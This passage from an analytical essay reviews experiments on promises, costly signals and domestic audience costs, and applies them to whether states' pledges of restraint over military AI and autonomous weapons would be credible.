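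| Voters or allies would notice a breach and punish it | Public | Some governments that expect to cheat would not risk making the pledge |
| A wants B to know the truth, but hawks would punish any promise of restraint | Private | A can be honest without losing support at home |
| A leak is fairly likely and would hurt a racing government much more than a restrained one | Private | Only a restrained government would take the risk |
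| Every type of government wants B to relax, and nobody else would react | Neither | Every type would say the same thing |

Governments can also make part of a message public and keep the rest private. Washington and Beijing announced publicly that an incident channel would exist, and could settle privately what to report through it. This arrangement suits incidents because a government may want its rival's help to contain a runaway system but fear how voters would react to the accident. It suits a pledge to slow development less well, because the two countries' interests diverge over how fast to move. Making a private pledge public, as Bessent did when he described the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on CNBC, adds information only if some listener would make an insincere government regret the announcement.

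## Laboratory games with free promises

Economists have paid people to play the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, with and without a chance to talk first. The players choose between neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and nobody mentions weapons. In an arms race, one choice would correspond to restraint and the other to arming.

Charness used such games to test Aumann's objection that a promise of restraint conveys nothing, because a player who means to arm would make the same promise. He recruited 252 people, nearly all students, at a university in Barcelona. In his stag hunts, each player earned 90 pesetas if both refrained and 70 if both armed (150 pesetas were worth about a dollar). If only one armed, that player earned 80 and the other earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. One player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both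 chose. They played ten rounds and never knew whom they faced.

| Game | Senders who promised restraint | Promises kept | Share of all choices that were restraint | Pairs in which both refrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 10% | 2% |

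Messages raised restraint in the stag hunt from 35% to 91%, which is hard to reconcile with Aumann's conclusion. But the results are fairly consistent with his point about inference. Almost every sender promised restraint, so the promise did little to distinguish one sender from another. A receiver who knew how senders behaved would have put the chance of restraint at 91% before reading the message and 94% after reading a promise. Being able to exchange promises made a larger difference, because people who could do so expected each other to keep them, while those who could not mostly armed.

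In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who broke a promise to a trusting partner earned 120 pesetas instead of 90, a gain of about 20 cents. That was enough to make messages nearly uninformative, very close to a babbling equilibrium. Senders who promised restraint refrained from arming 10% of the time, and senders who announced that they would arm refrained 11% of the time.

Charness also made some senders commit to a choice before they wrote their message, because Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument was strongest in that case. Most still promised restraint, but only 57% of those promises were true. Of the groups of six players, two almost always refrained, two soon armed almost always, and two never settled on either choice. His strictest statistical test could not distinguish these results from play without messages, though looser tests suggested a small benefit. In theory, the order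 should not matter, since the receiver cannot see the choice either way. Charness suspects that having the sender choose first draws the receiver's attention to the sender's motive for lying. If governments think similarly, a pledge should be less convincing when the rival knows that the pledger has already decided whether to arm.

### Why Manchester and Barcelona differed

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, got a much less hopeful result from 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Both players announced their intentions by computer at the same time and then chose. Each played ten rounds against ten different opponents and earned a pound for every 1,400 points.

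The experiment compared two stag hunts. In both, a player who refrained from arming earned 1,000 points if the other player also refrained and nothing if the other armed. In the first game, a player who armed earned 800 points whatever the other did, so a player who meant to arm gained nothing by lying. In the second, a player who armed earned 700 points if the other armed and 900 if the other refrained, so a player who meant to arm had the motive to lie that Aumann described: persuading the other to refrain was worth 200 points.

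| | Lying brings no gain | Lying brings a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrained, no messages | 2% of pairs | 5.5% of pairs |
| Both refrained, with messages | 70% of pairs | 18.5% of pairs |
| Promises of restraint kept | 87% | 45% |
| Mutual promises that both players kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |

Players promised restraint about equally often in the two games. In the game where players could gain by lying, messages still increased restraint from 19% of choices to 42%, but most promises were false.

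Charness ran the second Manchester game with 24 people in Barcelona, using his one-way paper slips. All 120 messages promised restraint, and senders kept 89% of those promises. Payoffs and timing do not explain the gap between the two laboratories, since both used the same game and, in this comparison, put the message before the choice. The number of speakers, the medium and the participants all differed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. Charness suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one. Contradictory announcements explain at most a small part of the gap, because about three-quarters of the broken promises in Manchester came from players whose opponents had also promised restraint.

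A modest difference in initial trust might be enough to produce these different results. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 87.5% likely to refrain. Senders in Barcelona kept their promises just often enough, so a receiver who trusted a promise earned 892 points on average, against 878 for arming. In Manchester, only half of the players refrained after mutual promises, so trusting earned 496 points and arming 799. Players were therefore right to trust promises in Barcelona and to distrust them in Manchester, and two governments with the same payoffs and promises could likewise end up in either position.

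The number of players who send messages has mattered in other games too. Charness reports that in 1992 Cooper and colleagues used the stag hunt in which lying brings no gain. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players refrained in none of the pairs without messages, 53% of those with one-way messages and 90% of those with two-way messages. An exchange of promises reassures both players, not only the listener. But Clark and colleagues' second game also had two-way messages, so the advantage seems to depend on the absence of a motive to lie.

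When Charness reran Cooper's game, senders chose to arm 23 times and had said so 20 of those times. In his own stag hunts, where a liar could gain, senders armed 30 times and had said so only 11 times. People who plan to arm are apparently much more honest when lying would gain them nothing, as the distinction between self-signalling and other messages would suggest.

Honest messages do not always lead to restraint, however. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which a player who armed wanted the other to arm too. Mutual arming earned each player 900 points and mutual restraint 1,000. About half the time, players announced that they would arm, and when both said so, they did on 21 of 22 occasions. They used honest messages to settle on the worse outcome, perhaps because the better one was worth only a little more.

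### Hidden types in the laboratory

Players in these games knew each other's payoffs, but in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, which Khan (2017) tested in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, they do not. Khan had 160 participants at the University of Birmingham play once each. A player who armed alone gained 5 points, and a player who did not arm when the opponent did lost 11. Each point was worth 50 pence. On average, one player in ten had an arming cost of 3 and would gain by arming whatever the opponent did. Four in ten had a cost of 5.1, and the rest had a cost of 9 in one version of the game and 8 in the other. Players knew these odds and their own cost, but not their opponent's.

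| Cost of arming for the most reluctant players | Armed without messages | Armed with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Khan expected more arming at a cost of 8, because fear should then spread to everyone. The small increase could easily be due to chance. The payoffs may partly explain why the increase was small, since a reluctant player with a cost of 8 who expects other such players to refrain is exactly indifferent between arming and refraining. Khan's own explanation is that players may not reason through enough rounds of "they will arm because they think I will arm".

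Talk almost eliminated the arms race. Six of the 80 players who could talk still armed, and about eight would be expected to be committed armers, so fear seems to have led few, if any, others to arm. But this is not evidence for Baliga and Sjöström's explanation of how talk works. Their arrangement works only if fairly tough players say "Hawk". With Khan's payoffs, a player whose cost is 5.1 would lose 3.06 points on average by saying "Hawk", but only 2.60 by saying "Dove" and arming, so the arrangement would collapse.

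Khan's players did better than the theory predicted. One difference from the Manchester experiment is that they could write to each other freely. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which free-form messages increased trust far more than prewritten ones with the same literal meaning. Long private conversations between officials may therefore build more trust than an agreed sentence in a communiqué, although they also give a skilled liar more opportunity to deceive.

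Khan also tested the model in which an extremist provokes an arms race. Players armed more with a third party's recommendation in some versions, but the difference was never statistically significant. They may have ignored the recommendation.

### Signals that cost something

If free promises fail where the gain from cheating is large, a state might try to prove its sincerity by paying for them. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, ran three experiments on sunk costs in a deterrence game. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, as Fearon's theory predicts, so payment carried information about their resolve. But receivers were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid. Quek later reported that free threats deterred 51% of the receivers who got one online and 56% of those in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

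Bradley found nearly the reverse with promises. In this online game, 204 receivers decided whether to entrust 16 tokens to a sender. If they did, the pot grew to 24 tokens, which the sender could share equally or keep. Before the receiver decided, the sender could send a fixed promise to share by positioning up to 20 sliders on a screen, which took about a minute. Receivers trusted promises more when they had taken more effort, but senders did not keep those promises significantly more often, and receivers did not say they expected them to. Bradley suggests that receivers were partly rewarding the effort. A follow-up experiment was inconclusive.

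These two experiments differ in many ways, but together they cast doubt on whether a rival will interpret a sacrifice correctly. A might give up something that only a sincere state would sacrifice and get no response, or it might win trust with a gesture that any state could make, sincere or not.

Quek later compared sunk, tied-hands, instalment and reducible costs in a survey that did not tie pay to respondents' answers. The 1,707 American adults surveyed in December 2017 read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory. They learned which type of cost the threat involved and whether that cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

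| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When costs were low, only reducible costs made the threat significantly more credible, by 0.93 points. When costs were high, three of the four types made it more credible: reducible costs by 1.84 points, sunk costs by 0.85 and tied hands by 0.46. The difference between a high instalment cost and none could be due to chance.

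The first column of scores weakens the case for reducible costs. All four groups read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Because respondents were randomly assigned, the wording probably caused this gap, which is larger than most of the effects of cost. A threat with a low reducible cost was rated only 4.04, below a free threat in the tied-hands wording. The result mildly supports Patell and Guest's refundable deposits, but Quek's respondents were judging a state that would recover its costs by going to war. *Quick on the Draw* notes that experiments on signals between states have mostly tested hostile signals and rarely reassurance.

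### From students to governments

The small stakes in these games probably make promises look more reliable than they would be between governments. Senders gave up only about 20 cents by keeping a promise, and even so about seven in ten senders in Charness's prisoner's dilemma promised restraint and then armed. Players also lost little by trusting a false promise. Charness increased the penalty for refraining alone, relative to arming, from about 13 cents to 47 cents, and restraint stayed near 90%, but no laboratory can make players fear conquest. In the earlier arms-race example, where arming lowers a state's payoff by 2 and a lead adds 1, a state that would lose 5 by falling behind can tolerate a 25% chance that its rival will arm. If it would lose 50, it can tolerate only about 2%, so it could not safely rely on promises broken 6% of the time, as they were in Barcelona.

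Anonymity probably biases the results the other way. A student who cheats a stranger faces no punishment in later rounds, while governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate. Governments also bring old grievances, which randomly paired students lack, and they can consult a record of each other's conduct. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* compares messages with information about what the other player did in the previous round. Messages worked better in games where talk should in theory be credible, and information about past conduct worked better where it should not be. A government that suspects its rival of wanting to exploit it should therefore give more weight to the rival's record than to its pledge.

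The payoffs in the repeated games also stayed fixed, and players learned after every round what their partner had chosen, so groups could quickly discover whether promises were worth believing. A state that secretly automates its targeting may deceive its rival for years, and the gain from doing so may grow with each new model. Both differences are likely to make promises less reliable in military AI than they were in the experiments.

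Experimenters tell players which game they are in, and this is the hardest difference to allow for when applying the results to states. Khan's result suggests that people can cope with not knowing whether a particular opponent is aggressive, but her players knew how common aggressive opponents were. Washington and Beijing have no such figure, and they may not agree on whether a state would gain by racing alone. If A believes that both states would rather refrain, it may expect B to receive its pledge as players did in Barcelona's stag hunt. If B thinks that A would gain by racing alone, it will treat the same pledge as players treated promises in the prisoner's dilemma, where fewer than one receiver in ten responded with restraint.

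## Survey experiments on publics in democracies

An elected leader who breaks a restraint pledge may lose votes, and that loss is the domestic part of K, the penalty for exposure in the model of tied hands. Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and Yoder thought hawkish voters were unlikely to mind. Political scientists have tested similar claims by describing an imaginary crisis to large numbers of people, varying what the president says and does, and asking whether they approve of the president's handling of it.

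Researchers turned to hypothetical crises because real ones give a biased picture of how voters punish broken commitments. A leader who expects heavy punishment for breaking a commitment will avoid making it, so the cases in which voters would be angriest rarely occur. In a survey, researchers can describe a president breaking any promise and randomly assign which respondents read about it.

### The standard design and what it mixes together

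Many researchers have copied the experimental design of Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. Some then read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to intervene but did nothing when the invasion continued. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower among the second group. American troops stayed out of the war in both stories, so the difference measures the audience cost of the empty threat.

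Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one scenario. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation. When he asked people why they disapproved, 72% cited the president's "saying one thing and doing another". Most were concerned about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority said they simply valued honesty.

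A rival cannot judge a threat from the 16 points alone. The president must choose between dropping the threat and going to war, and war may be unpopular too. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the approval lost by backing down with the approval lost by fighting. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and recorded approval after every outcome, including war. The same comparison matters for pledges of restraint, since a leader tempted to break one will consider whether breaking it or keeping it would be more popular.

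Tomz's two presidents differ in more than honesty, because one threatened a war and the other did not. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that voters may punish a leader for being inconsistent and also for threatening force at all, which the paper calls a belligerence cost. A pacifist who disapproves of an empty threat may object mainly to the threat itself rather than to the failure to carry it out. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) raises a similar objection and questions the evidence that voters punish empty threats because such threats damage the nation's reputation.

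The split between hawks and doves matters more for restraint pledges than for threats. When a leader drops a threat, the result is peace, which doves like. When a leader breaks a restraint pledge, the result is arming or fighting, so doves may be angry about both the inconsistency and the outcome. Hawks may dislike the inconsistency but still welcome the outcome. A penalty averaged over the whole public could therefore conceal anger among doves and approval among hawks.

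### Backing out and backing in

In his first inaugural address, in March 1861, Abraham Lincoln said there would be no invasion of the Southern states. After Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April, he wrote to a Maryland politician that he had no purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". That qualification left him some room to attack there, and by the end of June he was planning an attack on Southern forces at Manassas, in Virginia.

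If voters dislike inconsistency, they should punish a leader who acts after promising not to (backing in) as well as one who fails to act after threatening to (backing out). Earlier experiments included a president who promised to stay out, but not one who broke that promise. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) adds that case.

Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 people between June and August 2014 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 370. Everyone read about the same invasion. The president either "said the United States would stay out of the conflict" or threatened to send forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president then either sent forces or did not. The researchers avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and "stood firm", and never said whether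 an intervention succeeded or how many people died. Two groups also read that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed with the change.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval when new information explained the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |
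| Would send forces | Sent forces | 53% | – |
| Would send forces | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who took the same action after making different pledges. A president who threatened to go in but stayed out scored 22 points lower (margin of error 16 to 30) than one who had promised to stay out and did. A president who promised to stay out but went in scored 12 points lower (margin of error 4 to 19) than one who had threatened to go in and did. Levy and colleagues conclude that voters punish both kinds of inconsistency, but punish backing out of a threat more.

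A leader who has already pledged restraint can no longer choose to threaten instead. Keeping the promise leaves that leader with 51% approval and breaking it with 41%, a loss of 10 points. A leader who has made a threat has 53% approval after carrying it out and 29% after dropping it, a loss of 24 points. By this measure, a public threat ties a president's hands more than twice as tightly as a public promise of restraint. Still, voters did not on average punish the president for keeping the promise, even though the invasion continued.

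Kertzer and Brutger's distinction suggests one way to explain the four scores without an excuse. Voters might take 17 points off any president who breaks a commitment and 5 off any who makes a threat, and add 7 for defending the invaded country. Starting from 51%, these adjustments reproduce every score. A starting point and three adjustments can fit any four scores, so the fit doesn't prove that voters think this way, but it does show that they might dislike broken promises and broken threats equally. The 22-point gap would then be the 17 points for breaking a commitment plus the 5 for making a threat. The 12-point gap would be 17 minus 5, because in that comparison the president who made the threat also kept the commitment.

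On this reading, the 10-point loss from breaking a restraint pledge is 17 points of punishment for inconsistency less 7 points of support for the new policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the voters are hawks, who would add 25 points for the use of force, and half are doves, who would take off 11. The average gain from the policy is still 7 points and the overall loss is still 10, but the leader loses 28 points among doves and gains 8 among hawks. A president who depends on hawkish votes would then gain support that matters to him by breaking the pledge, even though the average voter disapproved. Levy and colleagues did not report a breakdown by hawks and doves, but B would need one to judge what a particular president had at stake.

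Their follow-up questions help explain why breaking a promise of restraint carries lower audience costs. Dropping a threat raised the share of people who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8. Dropping a threat also led many more people to say that the president had hurt the country's reputation, but backing in hardly did. Yet in both cases, the share who thought other countries would be less likely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points. People evidently noticed the damage to the country's credibility, but most did not hold it strongly against the president.

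Levy and colleagues offer another explanation, which matters for how governments word their pledges. The threat named the event that would trigger it, so anyone could see when the president failed to act. The promise to stay out had no stated conditions, and respondents may have silently added "at this time". If so, they did not think a president who intervened later had clearly broken the promise. The researchers propose comparing that wording with "under no circumstances will we ever intervene", but leave the comparison to later work.

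### Does the result hold up?

Quek, using a similar design, also found in 2017 that a public punishes a leader for violating a commitment to peace. In July and August 2021, Takei and Paolino repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that respondents again punished a president for dropping a threat, but not for breaking a promise to stay out. They supported the president who broke that promise no less than one who had been consistent.

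Takei and Paolino suggest that scholars may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that the penalty for it may depend on the time and the context. Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. The low end of the original margin of error for backing in was 4 points, and with groups of 370 people, chance can easily move the difference between two groups by 7. If the true penalty were only 4 or 5 points, a replication with groups that size would usually fail to detect it. The penalty for backing out is large enough to be detected almost every time.

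Another reason for caution is that the original sample was 58% male, compared with 48% of American adults, and 86% under 44, compared with 44%. Levy and colleagues found similar results within groups such as men, women and graduates, though some of these results could have been due to chance. Their survey also asked people what they thought of the president's first statement before revealing what the president did, which may have made the contradiction more obvious. A later, smaller round without that question produced similar overall results.

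An American president who openly breaks a promise of restraint and offers no excuse is therefore estimated to lose between zero and about 12 points. A rival that relied on the upper figure would be ignoring the other result from the same experiment.

### The price of an excuse

Governments that break a pledge usually explain why. In Levy and colleagues' survey, 41% approved of a president who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict. Approval rose to 51% when the president cited new information, the same as for a president who had kept the promise. This suggests that a leader with a good reason for breaking a pledge loses no approval.

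Excuses helped even more with threats, raising approval of a president who dropped one from 29% to 65%, 12 points higher than for a president who carried it out. A 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which supplied the idea, had found a weaker pattern. In that survey, 39% approved of a president who cited new information and dropped a threat, compared with 33% for one who had never made a threat, a difference that could be due to chance. So an excuse may give a leader a reason to abandon a threat, but at most it removes the reason to keep a restraint pledge.

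New information may have helped less after a broken promise because respondents had already assumed the president had some. Levy and colleagues asked people who had read of no new information whether they thought the president had received any. Those who read that the president went to war were 8 points more likely to say yes than those who read that the president dropped the threat. Perhaps people assume that a leader who promised peace and then fought must have had a reason.

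The excuse in the main survey had two parts, new intelligence and the agreement of military experts. Levy and colleagues later tested them separately and found that each reduced the penalty, intelligence slightly more. This makes it harder to rely on voters to enforce a pledge about AI, because they can often see when experts disagree but cannot check secret intelligence that a president cites about a rival's program. A government that planned to cheat could prepare its excuse before it made the pledge. If it thought it had an 80% chance of finding an excuse that voters would accept, a 10-point penalty for breaking the pledge would shrink to an expected 2 points, and to 1 if outsiders had only an even chance of detecting the breach.

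Voters in other democracies also seem to accept excuses. Nguyen Cao's *To war or not to war* studied how a Japanese government might back down after a rival's sudden act changed the situation, and found that several justifications reduced the audience cost. Like most of this research, the study concerns leaders who fail to act after taking a firm position, so it is only indirect evidence of how Japanese voters would treat a government that armed after promising not to.

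### Parties, opponents and the policy itself

In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested whether partisan loyalty protects a leader who backs down from a threat, since supporters might forgive the leader and opponents already disapprove. In an experiment run during the transition after the 2016 presidential election, they varied whether the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

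The finding is encouraging for the theory of audience costs, but it concerns threats. Republicans and Democrats can agree that an empty threat embarrasses the country, but they are less likely to agree about a broken promise of restraint if only one party wanted the restraint. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) distinguished a consistency effect (how much people care whether deeds match words) from a policy effect (how much they care about the deed itself). In his experiment on trade agreements, people who already held strong views on trade reacted much less to a broken agreement than people who did not.

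In Levy and colleagues' hypothetical invasion, 51% approved of a consistent president who stayed out and 53% approved of a consistent president who went in. Neither policy was clearly more popular, which left room for inconsistency to affect approval. Opinion on a real pledge may be more settled. If voters strongly wanted to race ahead in AI, a president could gain approval by breaking a pledge to slow down. If they strongly wanted a pause, they would punish a president for racing even without a pledge, so making one would add little constraint. A pledge adds the most constraint when many voters have no firm opinion on the policy and judge the president by whether the promise was kept.

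An opponent can also weaken the penalty. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) treats audience costs as changeable during a crisis and examines how de-escalation can release a leader from an earlier commitment. The target of a threat has good reason to make a conciliatory gesture, because it gives the leader who made the threat something to show voters in return for dropping it.

The incentives are reversed for pledges of restraint. State B wants A's leader to stay bound by a promise to keep humans in command, so B will not deliberately give the leader an excuse to break it, but it may do so by accident. If B tests an autonomous missile for its own reasons, A's leader can tell voters that the situation has changed, and many will agree. B can therefore strengthen A's pledge by avoiding acts that would serve as an excuse, which makes a unilateral promise somewhat like an exchange. An insincere A, in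 turn, has an incentive to exaggerate whatever B does.

### The cost of making the pledge

Voters may also penalise a leader for being conciliatory, even when the leader has broken no promise. According to an old saying, only Richard Nixon could go to China, because his record as an anti-communist protected him from the charge of weakness. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea in survey experiments published in 2019. They found that hawkish leaders have an advantage when they seek better relations with an enemy. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage remained whether the effort succeeded or failed.

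A dovish leader thus faces a larger domestic penalty for offering restraint. This does not necessarily make the offer more convincing to a rival, because the dove incurs the penalty whether or not the pledge is sincere, as with a sunk cost. Some sincere doves may stay silent to avoid looking weak, in which case a rival would be wrong to read their silence as a sign of bad intentions.

A hawk loses less political support by making the same pledge and, if hawkish voters would welcome a breach, also loses less by breaking it. B would find a hawk's promise of restraint surprising, and surprising statements are often informative, but the domestic audience does less to deter the hawk from breaking the promise. No experiment has yet shown which of these opposing effects is larger.

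### From troops to AI

None of these experiments concerned a promise about AI or autonomous weapons. The closest evidence is on public support for the weapons themselves. In two survey experiments, Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended on circumstances. Fear that other countries or armed groups would develop them made people more willing to see the United States develop them, and people were also more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. A president who had broken a pledge of restraint would probably cite both the foreign threat and the protection of troops.

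Such arguments would raise the 7 points that voters add for the new policy in the earlier adjustments. If that figure rose above 17, breaking the pledge would make the president more popular. The reverse could also happen. The September poll of Trump's supporters suggests that many would prefer a pause in AI. If a president promised a pause and then raced, people with that view would have both of the dove's reasons to object.

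The survey experiments probably overstate the penalty for a secret breach, because respondents always learn at once exactly what the president promised and did. A real breach might become known only after the president who made the promise had left office. Respondents also judge the president on this one matter, moments after reading about it, while voters in an election also consider prices, jobs and much else. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, however, the president broke a promise in order to help the victim of an invasion. A government that automated its weapons to gain an advantage would have a less sympathetic cause, so it could face a larger penalty if the breach became known and the public rejected its excuse.

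Their point about triggers suggests how a government could make more use of its voters. Instead of promising human control of "major" military actions, it could promise that a named officer will approve every strike, list the circumstances in which the rule would lapse, and commit to telling the legislature within a week if it did. Voters would then have a date and an event to judge by, and the president would find it harder to present an ordinary change of mind as a response to new information. Researchers could slightly change the existing questionnaire to test whether voters would punish a breach of such a promise more severely.

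## Evidence from authoritarian states, chiefly China

China's president does not face competitive elections, so voters cannot remove him for breaking a pledge of restraint. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that leaders can face audience costs without such elections, because in many autocracies the senior officials around a leader can remove him.

She set three conditions. The officials must be able and willing to act together. They must think worse of a leader who abandons a commitment than of one who never made it. And foreign governments must be able to see that the leader could lose his job.

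Acting together is hard because the officials face their own stag hunt. Suppose an official gains 1 from joining a plot that succeeds and loses 4 from joining one that fails. He will join only if he is at least 80% sure that enough colleagues will too. If the leader runs the secret police, raising the loss from failure to 19, the official has to be 95% sure. The officials who ousted Khrushchev in 1964 waited until they had secured the KGB. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo.

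Weeks tested her argument on disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force. If the target believed the challenger would fight, it should have been less likely to respond with military action.

| Regime of the challenger | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Established democracies, single-party states, monarchies in which the ruling family shares power | About 27% |
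| Military regimes | About 37% |
| New democracies | About 44% |
| Personalist regimes, where one man controls the security services and appointments | About 48% |

Single-party states did as well as democracies. Personalist regimes, new democracies and unstable autocracies did worse. Weeks expected monarchs who rule without their families to do badly too, but her estimate for them was too imprecise to tell whether they did.

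All of these disputes involved threats or force, and her second condition is harder to meet when the commitment is a promise of restraint. She says officials might punish a leader for bluffing because it damages the country's credibility or shows that he is incompetent. Secretly breaking a pledge of restraint does neither until someone exposes it. Politburo members would probably know about a secret weapons programme long before any voter could, but some of them would have approved it.

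### Permitting and stopping protest

Another political scientist, Jessica Chen Weiss, argued in 2013 that autocrats can also signal by allowing or stopping anti-foreign protests. Such protests are hard to repress and may turn against the government, according to ChinaFile's summary of her later book, *Powerful Patriots*. A government that allows them makes it harder for itself to concede. One that stops them uses up political capital at home for the sake of good relations, which Weiss regards as a credible signal of reassurance.

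She mainly compares two crises with the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese government let students demonstrate outside American diplomatic buildings. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the government prevented students from protesting in the streets.

Stopping a protest can distinguish a conciliatory government from one that wants a confrontation, because the second gives up more by doing it. Suppose any government that stops a protest loses 2 from public anger, and one preparing to escalate also loses bargaining power worth 4. If a calm response from the rival is worth 3 to either government, only the conciliatory one will stop the protest. But a government that hoped to exploit the rival's calm later might value it at 10, and would then stop the protest too. Stopping a protest is therefore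 better evidence of a government's intentions in the current crisis than of its intentions over the next decade.

Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, extends the argument to anger expressed online. He reconstructs the 2012 crisis over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China seized and the Philippines also claimed, and concludes that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter Philippine resistance. By visibly managing the anger, Beijing also assured Manila that its threat was conditional. Schelling thought every deterrent threat needs such an assurance, but this kind lasts only while the other side complies. Beijing could hardly support a pledge about military AI in the same way, since no crowds are demanding autonomous weapons.

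### What Chinese and Russian citizens punish

*Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen, 2021) provides the most detailed survey evidence. According to their 2018 preprint, Li and Chen gave Tomz's story of an invaded country to 3,261 Chinese adults in February and October 2014. Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher when the government threatened the invader and then did nothing than when it stayed out from the start. The difference was 5.6 points in the first round, which could have been due to chance, and 14 points in the larger second round.

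| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, United States | Rise in disapproval, China |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 16 | 12 |
| Displayed force | 16 | 7.5 |
| Used force without casualties | 23 | 6.8 |
| Used force with casualties | 32 | 13 |

The American penalty doubled as the president went further, while the Chinese penalty hardly changed. Li and Chen suggest that Chinese respondents were rewarding the government for showing strength, even though it later backed down. That would fit a nationalist public, but the 5-point drop between a verbal threat and a bloodless use of force is small enough to be due to chance.

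They worried that a story about China expelling an invader from a distant country was too American, so in May 2015 they asked another 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China promised troops and sent none than when it stayed neutral, and 10 points higher when it sent them and withdrew halfway. This experiment does test a promise, but it is a promise to act, which a government breaks by doing less than it said it would, whereas it breaks a pledge of restraint by doing more.

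Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, tested how Chinese citizens react to their government's threats in territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turned out to be empty. A Chinese leader can apparently please the public with tough language without tying his hands, as long as he doesn't say what act would trigger a response.

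An authoritarian leader may also have ways to retreat once a crisis has begun. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Four approaches raised approval of the leader above what a bare concession received: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, accepting United Nations mediation, citing the economic costs of war, and invoking China's peaceful identity. Backing down in the face of American military threats did not raise approval, and such threats may make the public more hostile. This study, too, tested reactions to a leader who failed to act rather than one who broke a promise to hold back.

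*Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes* (Smetana, 2025) also tested threats, in Russia. Russians disapproved of a leader who threatened military force and then backed down. Opponents of the country's leadership reacted much more strongly than its supporters. Li and Chen found a similar pattern in China, where disapproval rose by 6.3 points among Communist Party members when the government backed down, compared with 11 points among everyone else. They thought this cast doubt on Weeks's claim that regime insiders hold leaders to account. However, the gap could easily be due to chance, and most of the party's roughly 100 million members have no more say over who leads China than non-members do.

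If the Russian pattern is real, an average penalty exaggerates the danger to the leader, because the angriest citizens are those whose support he already lacks. They also have few ways to act on their anger. Three-quarters of the disapproving respondents in Li and Chen's first round said they would forward or write posts online, which the government can delete. Li and Chen argue that the Chinese government still has reason to worry, since anger online can lead to protests. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimated audience costs from the record of disputes between states. They found that a free press and rules for appointing or removing the executive mattered, as well as regime type. China has no free press, and in 2018 its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

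### Firmness and restraint

These experiments suggest that a leader who drops a threat against another country offends both citizens who dislike broken commitments and citizens who want him to be firm, while one who breaks a promise of restraint may please the second group. In Levy and colleagues' American survey, support for the use of force may have offset part of the penalty for breaking such a promise, and in a more nationalist public it could offset all of it.

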